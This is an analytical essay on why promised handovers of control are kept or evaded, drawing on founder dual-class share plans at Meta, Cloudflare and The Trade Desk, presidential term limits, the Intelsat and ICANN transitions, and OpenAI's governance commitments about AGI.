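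Zuckerberg also stood to gain personally. Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, reports that he controlled 60.6% of the votes and could sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once, partly to pay a proposed Californian wealth tax. According to the shareholders' complaint, he first asked in August for 20 Class C shares per existing share and a pay package. The committee called this "excessive" and offered a dividend that depended on the tax becoming law. Barrett (2026), in *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California*, reports that the final plan came with a condition that he stay in the state for eight years.

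With 20 shares instead of one, he could have sold 95% of his economic stake and kept every vote. So the committee won a concession, unless his first request was only an opening bid. The plaintiffs say he bullied its members by threatening to leave California and to block any new issue of voting shares. They say the threat to leave was empty because the tax would apply to anyone who had lived in the state on January 1, 2026.

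Meta answers that its board unanimously approved the plan on the recommendation of an independent committee. Scott (2026), in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta*, reports that ten lawsuits have been combined into a single case. The company had planned to create the shares on January 19, 2027, but has agreed to wait while the case proceeds. A trial is due in April.

Meta still has no end date for founder control, and when it abandoned its earlier plan, it made no lasting commitment to shareholders not to try again. When a lawsuit ends because the company withdraws its plan, the founder may be free to revive it once circumstances or the law are more favorable. Since 2025, Delaware has allowed a suitable committee's approval to protect this kind of plan from most fairness claims.

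### Cloudflare and the meaning of good faith

The first major test of that protection came from Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites. In June 2026 it asked shareholders to approve a class of non-voting shares and an exchange of the founders' shares for new preferred stock, as Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Proxy filing summary* (2026) records. Two shareholders sued before the meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare's Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026) reports their claim that the founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, could sell about $3.6 billion of Class C shares without affecting their votes and keep control with as little as 2% of the company.

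If supervoting shares carry ten votes each, issuing one Class C share per existing share would let founders keep a majority of the votes with no less than about 4.5% of the equity. To keep control with 2%, they would need a larger issue, more votes, or a definition of control that requires less than a majority. Founders with a 2% stake would bear only two cents of each dollar that a bad decision cost the company.

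Cloudflare defended the plan as a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged, according to Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*. This argument has some merit, because founders who must choose between selling shares and keeping control may become frustrated and leave. But having most of their wealth in shares would normally tie them to the company's success, and the plan would let them sell many of those shares.

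In October the Delaware Court of Chancery temporarily blocked the plan. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the committee acted to appease the founders rather than to advance the company's interests. The decision was preliminary, so the court has not yet found that the committee did so.

Judge J. Travis Laster accepted that the 2025 law applied. He also found the directors independent and not negligent, according to Tian (2026) in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*. But the law requires a committee to act in good faith, and Laster doubted that this one had. He used the idea of a controlled mindset, an argument that had failed against The Trade Desk four years earlier.

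Fioravanti had seen no allegation that Green pressured his committee, whereas the Cloudflare case involved claims that Prince had bullied the board. The Trade Desk had also won a separate vote of its outside shareholders, which gave the court another reason to defer.

Tian thinks the ruling defeats the purpose of the new law, which was to make courts defer to independent directors. In earlier Delaware cases, directors acted in bad faith only if they knowingly neglected their duties, and even gross negligence was not enough. Tian argues that Laster inferred bad faith from weak evidence, such as the directors' use of the encrypted messaging app Signal and the chief executive's hot temper. If Tian is right, no board could be sure that a court would uphold its approval.

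The worry about uncertainty is serious, but the legal objection is less convincing. Delaware's supreme court said in its 2006 *Disney* decision that directors also act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue some purpose other than the company's interests. A committee that set out to please the founders might fit that description even if its members had no financial ties to them and did their paperwork carefully. Tian may still be right that a bad temper and a messaging app are weak evidence of that intent.

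Laster allowed an immediate appeal, and Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026) reported on November 19 that the company had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the plan. The appeal will probably matter beyond Cloudflare. If the court sides with the company, Meta's committee approval will be much harder to challenge in court. If it upholds the ruling, founders will need committees that really bargain with them, even though the law no longer requires a vote of outside shareholders. Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Alon-Beck said Cloudflare stock case points to corporate overhaul's blind spots* (2026), thinks the case could decide whether plans that entrench founders remain subject to traditional court review.

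The shareholders reportedly object that the founders could sell most of their shares and keep the votes, not that Cloudflare would postpone a date. The plan would therefore make the ordinary limit on founder control ineffective without formally breaking a promise to end that control.

### The founders' defence

Green's best argument in 2020 was that his control had worked. His company listed at $18 a share, and when he sold shares after the vote, he received an average of about $800, 44 times as much. A shareholder who had made that much money under Green might reasonably have wanted to keep the arrangement. In his letter to the committee, Green also argued that the original reasons for founder control had become stronger because the company now faced a pandemic and unusually volatile markets.

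Some broader evidence supports him. Berger and colleagues cite an analysis by the index company MSCI which found that shares with unequal votes beat the market between November 2007 and August 2017. Leaving them out of indexes would have reduced investors' returns by about 0.3 percentage points a year. MSCI's more recent figures for companies listed since 2011 are much less favourable, so the result depends heavily on the period and companies compared.

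Good results under founder control do not show that the founder's extra votes caused them. Green could have remained chief executive after losing his voting majority, as many founders do. Outside shareholders would have had little reason to dismiss him after he had multiplied the value of their shares. The extra votes would matter most if those shareholders later wanted to remove him against his will.

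That possibility became less remote after the second extension. The Trade Desk's shares had a one-year return of −72.9%, according to Boardroom Alpha's figures from 2026. Some of the loss may have come before the September vote, and a fall in the share price does not prove that Green had managed the company badly. Allowing for a share split in 2021, the shares were still worth roughly ten times their price at the listing. But under the original schedule, outside shareholders would have gained control in December 2025 and could have decided whether he should stay, whereas now they may have to wait until 2035.

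The other defence is that investors bought the shares knowing that the founder could amend the charter, so they have less reason to complain when the founder does so. Berger and colleagues point out that large institutions complain about dual-class shares but keep buying them.

This argument is strong for an investor who chose the shares and could easily have avoided them, but weaker for people who hold them only through an index fund. The Trade Desk joined the S&P 500 in July 2025, days before the company fixed the list of shareholders who could vote on the second extension. Four large index fund managers, State Street, Vanguard, BlackRock and Geode, together held nearly 29%, according to Boardroom Alpha's list of the company's largest holders.

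Investors also relied on the rules for changing the charter, and those rules changed. Someone who bought Trade Desk shares in 2016 would have known that the founder might seek an extension, and that Delaware courts would review it strictly unless outside shareholders approved. By 2025 the company had moved to Nevada, and Delaware had relaxed its own rules. An investor in 2016 might have foreseen one of these changes, but it seems unreasonable to say they agreed to both.

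Suppose a sunset clause would be worth $500 million to outside shareholders if it took effect. If they think there is a 90% chance that it will, they should pay up to $450 million more for the shares at the listing, but only up to $100 million more if they think the chance is 20%. A founder who later says that everyone expected an extension is in effect claiming that the clause was worth little from the start and that investors paid little for it.

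That may sometimes be true, but each extension gives investors in later companies a reason to trust such promises less. A founder who really means to give up control in ten years will therefore find it harder to get a better price by promising to do so.

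## Promised handovers of power by governments and international bodies

Courts constrain a founder who postpones a sunset date more than a president who breaks a promise to leave office, because the president may appoint the judges, command the police and lead the party that can change the constitution. Holding such a president to the promise requires something other than a lawsuit.

### Why a ruler cannot sign a binding contract

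The economist Daron Acemoglu made the general argument in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain at no cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. If the same were true in politics, harmful rulers would not last. Suppose staying in power is worth $10 billion to a ruler and costs the citizens $40 billion. If the citizens paid the ruler $20 billion to leave, both sides would gain.

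Acemoglu argues that nobody can enforce a deal in which citizens pay a ruler to give up power, because the power to enforce contracts is part of what the ruler is selling. If the citizens pay first, the ruler can keep the money and stay, and if the ruler leaves first, the citizens control the treasury and the courts and have no reason to pay. The ruler could instead promise to stay and govern better, but could break that promise at any time. By contrast, when Hubbell paid its supervoting shareholders to give up their extra votes, either side could have sued the other.

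A departed ruler can partly enforce payment without a court by threatening to return by force. If the ruler has a chance *q* of succeeding when the citizens refuse to pay, refusing costs them an expected 40*q* billion dollars. They will pay the ruler's minimum of $10 billion only if *q* is at least one quarter, and a ruler with that much chance of retaking power has not really given it up.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a later laboratory experiment that broadly supported the argument. Players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if doing so meant redistributing political power. The stakes were far smaller than those of a presidency.

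*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from Tajikistan. The 1997 peace accord that ended the country's civil war limited the president to a single seven-year term, partly to give Islamist politicians a chance at the office. President Emomali Rahmon's term was due to end in 2006, but he held a referendum in 2003 that allowed him two more terms, and another in 2016 that removed the limit. The opposition could demand the promise while it was fighting, but it presumably had much less to bargain with once the war was over.

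### How often presidents stay

A term limit resembles a sunset clause with a fixed date. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes term limits as a precommitment by which a country restricts its future ability to keep a popular leader.

Versteeg and colleagues looked at every country that had a presidential term limit at some point after 2000, apart from a few very small or unusual ones. They found that a president's final permitted term expired 234 times, in 106 countries, between 2000 and August 2018. A president who extended a term and then reached the new limit counts twice. Using news reports and academic work, they wrote a memo for each country on whether anyone tried to get round the limit, how, and with what result.

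Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts to get around presidential term limits, six of which would have benefited a past or future president instead of the one in office. They describe the 60 as about a third of the presidents who reached their limit, but 60 out of 234 is 26%. Outside the strongest democracies, they say, about half of presidents tried to stay in office.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
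|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Two thirds of the attempts succeeded, so presidents evaded 40 of the 234 limits, or 17%. The other 83% includes many established democracies where hardly anyone expects a president to stay, which may make the record look better than that of corporate sunset clauses. If about half of presidents elsewhere try to stay and two thirds of those succeed, roughly one in three gets past the limit.

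The success rate is also a poor guide to how an average president would fare, because presidents who expect to fail seldom try to stay. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay but never pursued it because he knew it would not work. Versteeg and colleagues do not count his case as an attempt.

None of the 60 attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution, although the earlier survey by Ginsburg and colleagues found nine such cases, most of them before 1980. Presidents now prefer methods that are at least arguably legal, and several of these resemble what founders have done. A new constitution that restarts the count of terms works much like a company's move to another state with a new charter. Vladimir Putin complied with the term limit only formally, through an arrangement in which Dmitry Medvedev held the Russian presidency for one term while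 Putin kept control.

Paul Kagame's extension in Rwanda, like Jeff Green's first one at The Trade Desk, came with a stricter rule for later. The constitution required a three-quarters vote in both chambers of parliament and a referendum to change the term limit, and 98.9% of voters approved. The new rule limits presidents to two five-year terms, but Kagame first received an extra seven-year term that doesn't count toward the limit, so he can stay until 2034.

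Among the amendments, all 16 attempts to abolish the term limit succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed. The likely reason, according to Versteeg and colleagues, is that only very powerful presidents try to abolish the limit, and weaker ones ask for less.

The count leaves out presidents whose terms had not expired by August 2018, and several have stayed in office since. Xi Jinping's second term was due to end in 2023, but China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018 and he began a third. Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Putin could run again, and El Salvador's legislature abolished the country's presidential term limit in 2025.

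### What stopped the others

In 12 of the 15 failed amendments, the president met unexpected resistance. Four of the 12 gave up quickly. The other eight pressed on, often by intimidating opponents, and provoked serious unrest.

In 2017, President Horacio Cartes of Paraguay seemed likely to win an amendment that would let him run again. His party had majorities in both chambers, and supporters of a former president, Fernando Lugo, joined him because Lugo also wanted to run again. The Senate passed the amendment. Another party then called its supporters into the streets, and close to 3,000 people protested in the capital. Protesters burned part of the Congress building, and one protester died. Journalists' associations and the Catholic Church also opposed the plan. Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run, Congress voted the amendment down, and he left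 office in 2018.

Such surprises seem possible for two reasons. People in repressive countries often hide their real opinions, so a president may overestimate his support. And a term limit is so clear that everyone can see when a president is trying to evade it, which gives scattered opponents a reason to unite. China's government, for example, routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it, but it amended the term limit before Xi reached it.

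Courts did much less to stop presidents. Colombia's Constitutional Court prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, and Versteeg and colleagues found no other national court that had done anything similar. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30% of the successful evasions, courts helped the president. Burundi's court, for instance, ruled that Pierre Nkurunziza's first term did not count toward the limit.

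Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents of term-limit evasion would do better to build broad movements than to rely on courts. This fits the attempts they recorded, but fear of the courts may deter some presidents from trying, and those cases would not appear in the data. Enforcing a promise through protest is also difficult, and it requires a public that knows about the promise and can assemble in large numbers.

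Stricter wording can help, but it may not stop a leader from replacing the whole constitution. Tunisia's 2014 constitution made its term limit impossible to amend. President Kais Saied replaced that constitution in 2022, although he kept a limit of two terms in the new one.

### Intelsat

The United States has given up control of two international communications systems that it dominated, although no court could have forced it to. The first was Intelsat, the satellite organisation that some proposals for governing AGI use as a model.

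Intelsat began under a temporary treaty that governments signed in Washington in August 1964. Member countries would jointly own communications satellites, each paying a fixed percentage of the cost and holding the same percentage of the votes. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the starting shares of 19 countries. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Comsat, a private company set up under an American law of 1962, held the American share and also managed the system.

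New members would reduce everyone's share, but the treaty limited the newcomers' combined share to 17%. As long as the United States kept paying its part of the costs, its share could fall no lower than 0.83 × 61% = 50.6%, so it would keep its majority for as long as the temporary treaty lasted.

The United States held a majority of the votes but could not decide everything alone. On 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore needed partners with 12.5% of the votes, and Britain and France together had enough. If a dispute held up the early satellites for 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points, just above Britain's share. The other members could not decide anything without the United States.

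The treaty also set a timetable for replacing itself. The governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969, and its options included making the temporary rules permanent. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and members would "seek to ensure" that a new treaty took effect by January 1, 1970. The temporary rules would stay in force until it did, so the United States, which had promised to renegotiate its control, would keep that control if the talks failed.

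The talks ran past the target, and governments did not open the new treaty for signature until August 1971. It took effect on February 12, 1973, just over three years late. The voting rules come from the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 61% at first, with a floor of about 50.6% | At most 40% |
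| Basis of the share | Fixed percentages | Use of the satellites |
| Support the US needed to pass an important measure | 12.5% of the votes | At least three other board members and two thirds of all votes |
| Support the US needed to block one | None | Three other board members |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |

Under the last voting rule, an important decision needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three board members, however many votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could keep the others from reaching two thirds, but it needed at least three other members on its side to block a decision, because the rest of the board could otherwise outvote it. The board would have about 20 members, plus up to five for groups of smaller countries. A separate assembly gave every country one vote.

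### Why the United States agreed

This treaty could not take effect without the consent of the United States. It needed the approval of two thirds of the member countries, which together had to hold two thirds of the shares, and the United States held more than half.

The United States' reasons for giving ground are partly a matter of inference. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, recalled in a COMSAT History interview that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" for six years. The 1964 treaty had promised talks, and a central issue in them was whether and how to make the organisation more international. An American refusal to move would have confirmed the suspicion that the "interim" arrangements were permanent.

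The United States also needed its partners. An international telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end, and foreign governments or their telephone companies controlled the stations abroad. Any member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed. Few countries had an alternative in 1964, but by 1967 France and West Germany had agreed to build a communications satellite of their own. The American majority would have been worth much less if the organisation's main customers had left.

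The new treaty also protected several American interests. Comsat kept its management contract for six more years. Members planning a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid causing it significant economic harm. A smaller share also meant lower costs for the United States. On the original estimate of $200 million for the satellites, 61% came to $122 million, while 40% would have been $80 million. Under the 1973 rules, a country's investment was based on its use of the system, so the United States no longer had to pay a fixed majority of the costs.

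### The internet's naming system

The handover of the internet's naming system took much longer. Computers find a website by looking up its name, starting from a master list called the root zone. The list shows which endings exist, such as .com or .uk, and which organisation runs each one. Whoever approves changes to this list could in principle remove a country's ending from the internet. The US government had this power because it had paid for the research that led to the internet.

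In June 1998, the US Department of Commerce announced in a policy statement known as the White Paper that it would hand management of the internet's domain name system to a private non-profit body. It hoped to finish before 2000 and set September 30, 2000, as the latest date. The new body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), started work in California that autumn under an agreement with the department. The government ended its oversight on October 1, 2016, sixteen years late.

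| Deadline | What the government did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | Extended its supervision a year at a time, to 2003 | ICANN had not finished the agreed preparations |
| September 2003 | Extended it to 2006 | ICANN still lacked stable agreements with other bodies that ran parts of the system |
| September 2006 | Extended it to 2009 | The government wanted more progress on ICANN's accountability |
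| September 2009 | Ended general supervision but kept approval of root zone changes | Security and stability of the root zone |
| September 2015 | Extended the root zone contract by a year | The handover plan was not ready |

The early delays had a reasonable basis, because ICANN was new and several organisations that ran important parts of the system had not yet accepted its authority. But the government judged whether ICANN was ready, and it could move any deadline.

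In June 2005 the government announced that it would keep its role in approving changes to the root zone, with no end date. Its reason was now that other governments were pressing for international control at a United Nations summit, and American officials worried about what might replace their oversight. From then until 2014, the promise is better described as withdrawn than postponed.

On March 14, 2014, the Department of Commerce announced that it would give up its role after all. It described this as the last step of the plan from the 1990s, now that ICANN had matured, but the timing suggests another cause, the exposure of American surveillance of the internet. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, had revealed the extent of that surveillance in June 2013. That October the heads of ICANN and the other main technical bodies publicly called for faster internationalisation,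 and Brazil announced a global conference on the subject. The American role had become an argument for those who wanted governments to run the internet together, which the United States strongly opposed.

The department therefore said it would not accept any plan that put governments in charge. ICANN and its users spent two years designing a plan that met this condition and gave the internet community new powers, including the power to remove ICANN's board. The department approved the plan in June 2016.

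Some members of Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, tried to stop the handover. Congress had already barred the department from spending money on it, but that ban ended with the budget year on September 30, the same day as the root zone contract. Opponents needed a new law to block the handover after that, and Congress did not pass one. Four states sued, but on September 30 a federal judge in Texas refused to intervene, and the contract expired.

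The default probably mattered at this stage. In 2000 the transfer required the government to decide that ICANN was ready, whereas in 2016 it would happen unless someone stopped it. A corporate sunset clause also takes effect unless someone stops it.

### Dates, exits and what the holder still gains

| | Was the date fixed? | Could others walk away? | Did the holder still gain from control? |
|---|---|---|---|
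| Presidential term limits | Yes, in the constitution | Hardly, though they could protest | Usually a great deal |
| Intelsat | A target, with a required report and conference | Yes, on three months' notice | Yes, if its partners stayed |
| Internet naming | A target, later abandoned, and then a contract that expired | In theory, at the risk of splitting the internet | Little, and at a growing diplomatic cost |

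The firmness of the date only partly explains whether power is handed over. Presidents had the firmest dates and evaded 17% of them, while the United States missed its looser targets for Intelsat and the internet but eventually gave up control of both. These two cases were included because the handovers eventually happened, so they cannot show how often such promises are kept. Firm dates did force presidents who wanted to stay to act openly and in advance, which gave their opponents time to organise. Intelsat's timetable may have helped similarly, because it required the United States to call a conference by a certain month, whether or not it was ready. The 1998 plan for the internet had no such requirement, and that handover was delayed five times as long.

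The ability to leave mattered most at Intelsat, where it gave the smaller members bargaining power even though they could never win a vote. Internet operators could also have stopped using the American-approved root zone, since they follow it by choice. But rival root zones could have sent the same name to different websites, so nobody wanted to be the first to switch, and the threat stayed mostly implicit. Citizens cannot easily leave a country whose president stays too long, but protest can have a similar effect, because a president gains less from office when the country is in revolt.

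The cases probably differ most clearly in how much the holder of power would lose. A president who leaves office may lose income, status and protection from prosecution, and Acemoglu's argument implies that the president cannot count on a successor's promise to make up for those losses. The officials who let the root zone contract expire lost nothing comparable. The government had made little visible use of its veto over the list, and keeping the veto mainly served to prevent other governments from taking over, which the 2014 conditions also did.

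The United States kept some influence in both cases. It still had more votes at Intelsat than any other country, and ICANN remained a California corporation, subject to American courts.

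## OpenAI's promises about who would control AGI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. By the summer of 2017 its founders had decided that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing power, and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. They negotiated for about six weeks over who would control it. Elon Musk, the largest donor, asked for temporary control and described his terms in emails that OpenAI (2024) later published.

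### Musk's plan for the board

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own 50% to 60% of the equity. On September 12 he explained his plan for the board to Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research. Musk said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Investors in the first round, mainly Musk, would appoint four directors. Holders of common stock, in practice the co-founders Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, would elect three.

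Later investors, allies and independent directors would then join until the board had 12 members, or about 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". But adding or removing a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors.

| Directors on the board | Musk's four seats as a share | Votes needed to add one more |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 |
| 9 | 44% | 8 |
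| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 |

With four of seven seats, Musk's appointees could have decided any ordinary question by themselves. Eight days earlier, Brockman and Musk's go-between, Shivon Zilis, had exchanged messages about a version in which Musk got three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger. Three seats against three would have been a tie, so the fourth seat would have given him control.

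Six of the seven directors had to agree to expand the board, so at least three of Musk's four appointees had to support it. The promised dilution of his majority therefore depended on people he had appointed. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman could also block an expansion, since any two directors could, but that would have left the board at seven, with Musk's majority intact.

Once two directors had been added, Musk's side would have had four votes out of nine, and it could not have added or removed directors to regain its majority without the others' help. So the plan would have been fairly binding once the board had grown, but nothing required the board to start growing. An automatic limit, such as having Musk's fourth seat lapse after two years, would have ended his majority without anyone's consent.

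The email also did not specify who could change these rules. With four of seven directors and more than half of the equity, Musk might have been able to amend the charter on his own, unless it gave the other shareholders a veto.

### "Despite current intent to the contrary"

On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", though he had said he did not want such control. They feared that he would keep control as the company approached AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". As evidence, they cited his insistence on becoming chief executive, a job he said he hated.

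Musk had apparently told OpenAI's researchers that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual. In 2017 they could have crippled the company by leaving, which gave Musk a strong reason to keep his promise to give up control. Later he could have replaced them, and he would have had more to lose by keeping it. The researchers expected their bargaining power to fade, unlike Intelsat's smaller members, who kept theirs.

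Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

OpenAI released the emails in December 2024 to answer a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. It chose which emails to publish and blacked out parts of them, so the selection probably favours its case, but some of the material supports Musk. His plan would have left him with a quarter of the votes on a full board, and he wrote that if everyone else he and his co-founders had invited to join opposed them, "we should probably lose". He thought close votes were rare on boards of sensible people, so the exact numbers would hardly matter. He also had a fair complaint about paying for an organisation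 whose leaders might leave.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment and did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him. The founders never adopted the plan, so nobody can know whether Musk would have kept his promise. Their objection was sound either way, because it concerned what Musk would have been able to do.

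### The elected governance board

OpenAI's leaders have also promised that control over AGI would not stay with a few people. In a June 2015 email to Musk, Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. By 2016 he had a more democratic plan, telling the New Yorker that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, according to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*.

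No such election has taken place. In 2023 Altman suggested instead that governments and trusted international institutions could write a document for AI developers to follow. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still holds that democratic processes, rather than AI labs alone, should settle key decisions about AI. But he no longer mentions an elected board or gives a date.

OpenAI needed nobody's agreement to change this plan, because it existed only as a remark in an interview. It is probably better to call it an abandoned idea than a broken promise, since Altman said OpenAI was looking for a method and never said it had found one.

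### The Charter

OpenAI made firmer commitments in the Charter it published in April 2018, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

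This second promise is unusual because OpenAI would give up the chance to control AGI. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was close enough to building AGI and had the right values. It could easily conclude that no competitor qualified, since its founders had worried in 2017 that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's plans to restructure, lists the stop-and-assist promise among the commitments that survived the restructuring. But Altman's 2026 principles don't include it. He expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Working with competitors for a period is a much smaller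 concession than agreeing to stop competing with one of them and help it.

The principles also omit the Charter's statement that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, which Euronews (2026) quoted when comparing the two documents. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

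Altman argues that nobody can foresee how AI will develop, so OpenAI must be ready to change its positions as it learns more. This is a reasonable defence for changing many policies, such as how soon to release a new model, but a weak one for abandoning a promise about power, which is useful only if the company keeps it when it would rather not. Altman also promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but OpenAI gives no reason in the 2026 principles for leaving out the promise to stop and assist.

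### The profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. The Windfall Clause, a later proposal, would similarly have AI developers promise to share any extreme profits.

The cap was also about control. In an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI published with the 2017 emails, Altman called the capped-profit structure the only way to raise enough money and still "give the AGI to humanity". He added that it let the board cancel all equity if safety required it.

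OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. Let *V* be the total that the company eventually pays its owners, and *C* the most that capped investors could have received. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets *V* − *C* once the investors have had their share. With ordinary stock it gets 0.26*V*. The two are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74 ≈ 1.35C.

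If *C* is $100 billion and the company pays out $120 billion, the nonprofit receives $20 billion under the cap and about $31 billion with the stake. At $1 trillion, it receives $900 billion under the cap and $260 billion with the stake. The change therefore benefits the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but leaves it with far less if AGI produces the enormous profits that the cap was meant to redirect. The real *C* was probably higher, because later investors had caps of their own. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap.

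Altman argued in May 2025 that the cap on investors' profits had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not now that there were many strong AI companies. Competition does make it less likely that one company will capture most of the profits from AGI. But if competition kept profits low, investors would never reach the cap, so it would cost them nothing. They evidently thought it might, since they had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring.

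### The dismissal and return of Altman

Until 2025 the nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff. Altman presented this as a safeguard, saying in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

Five months later the board did fire Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, soon joined them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. The philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker that the board had turned out to be unable to fire Altman, "and that was bad".

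The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* describes the board as now entirely subordinate to Altman, and Altman as subordinate to his financial backers. That goes further than the evidence. The new board commissioned a law firm to review Altman's dismissal. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The new board then declared its full confidence in him, so on OpenAI's account the organisation corrected a mistake.

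The board's legal power was not enough to make the dismissal last. Sutskever and Brockman had predicted in 2017 that the threat to leave would lose its force as AGI came closer, but six years later the staff's threat to leave was still strong enough to defeat the board. It protected the chief executive, though the founders had thought of such a threat as a check on one. The nonprofit could keep its formal control only by using it in ways that most of the staff would tolerate.

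### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its charitable mission had "remained its North Star".

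Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it through a special share. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explain that this "Class N" share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over safety and security decisions.

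Class N stock separates votes from ownership more completely than supervoting shares do, because the Foundation could sell all of its ordinary stock and still choose the board. (Anthropic also lets a body without a financial stake elect directors.) OpenAI has set no date for the Foundation's control to end. Permanent control by the Foundation is less worrying than permanent control by a founder, because the Foundation must put its mission ahead of the share price and has no private owners to enrich.

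The safeguard works only if the Foundation is willing to overrule the company. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been overruling themselves. Aguilar and Bracy also note that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions". The Foundation could therefore read the phrase broadly if it wanted to challenge the company, or so narrowly that it hardly ever applied if it did not.

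According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, OpenAI's new structure keeps the commitment to a mostly independent board but removes the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once someone has built it. Under the earlier structure, OpenAI excluded AGI from its commercial licences so that the nonprofit could decide what to do with it.

OpenAI argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation can now do more good, because the company's success will make the Foundation's stake more valuable and so pay for more philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against the risks of AI. This answers the complaint that the public will not share in the profits, but not the objection about control, because a foundation can give away billions without having any influence over how the company uses AGI.

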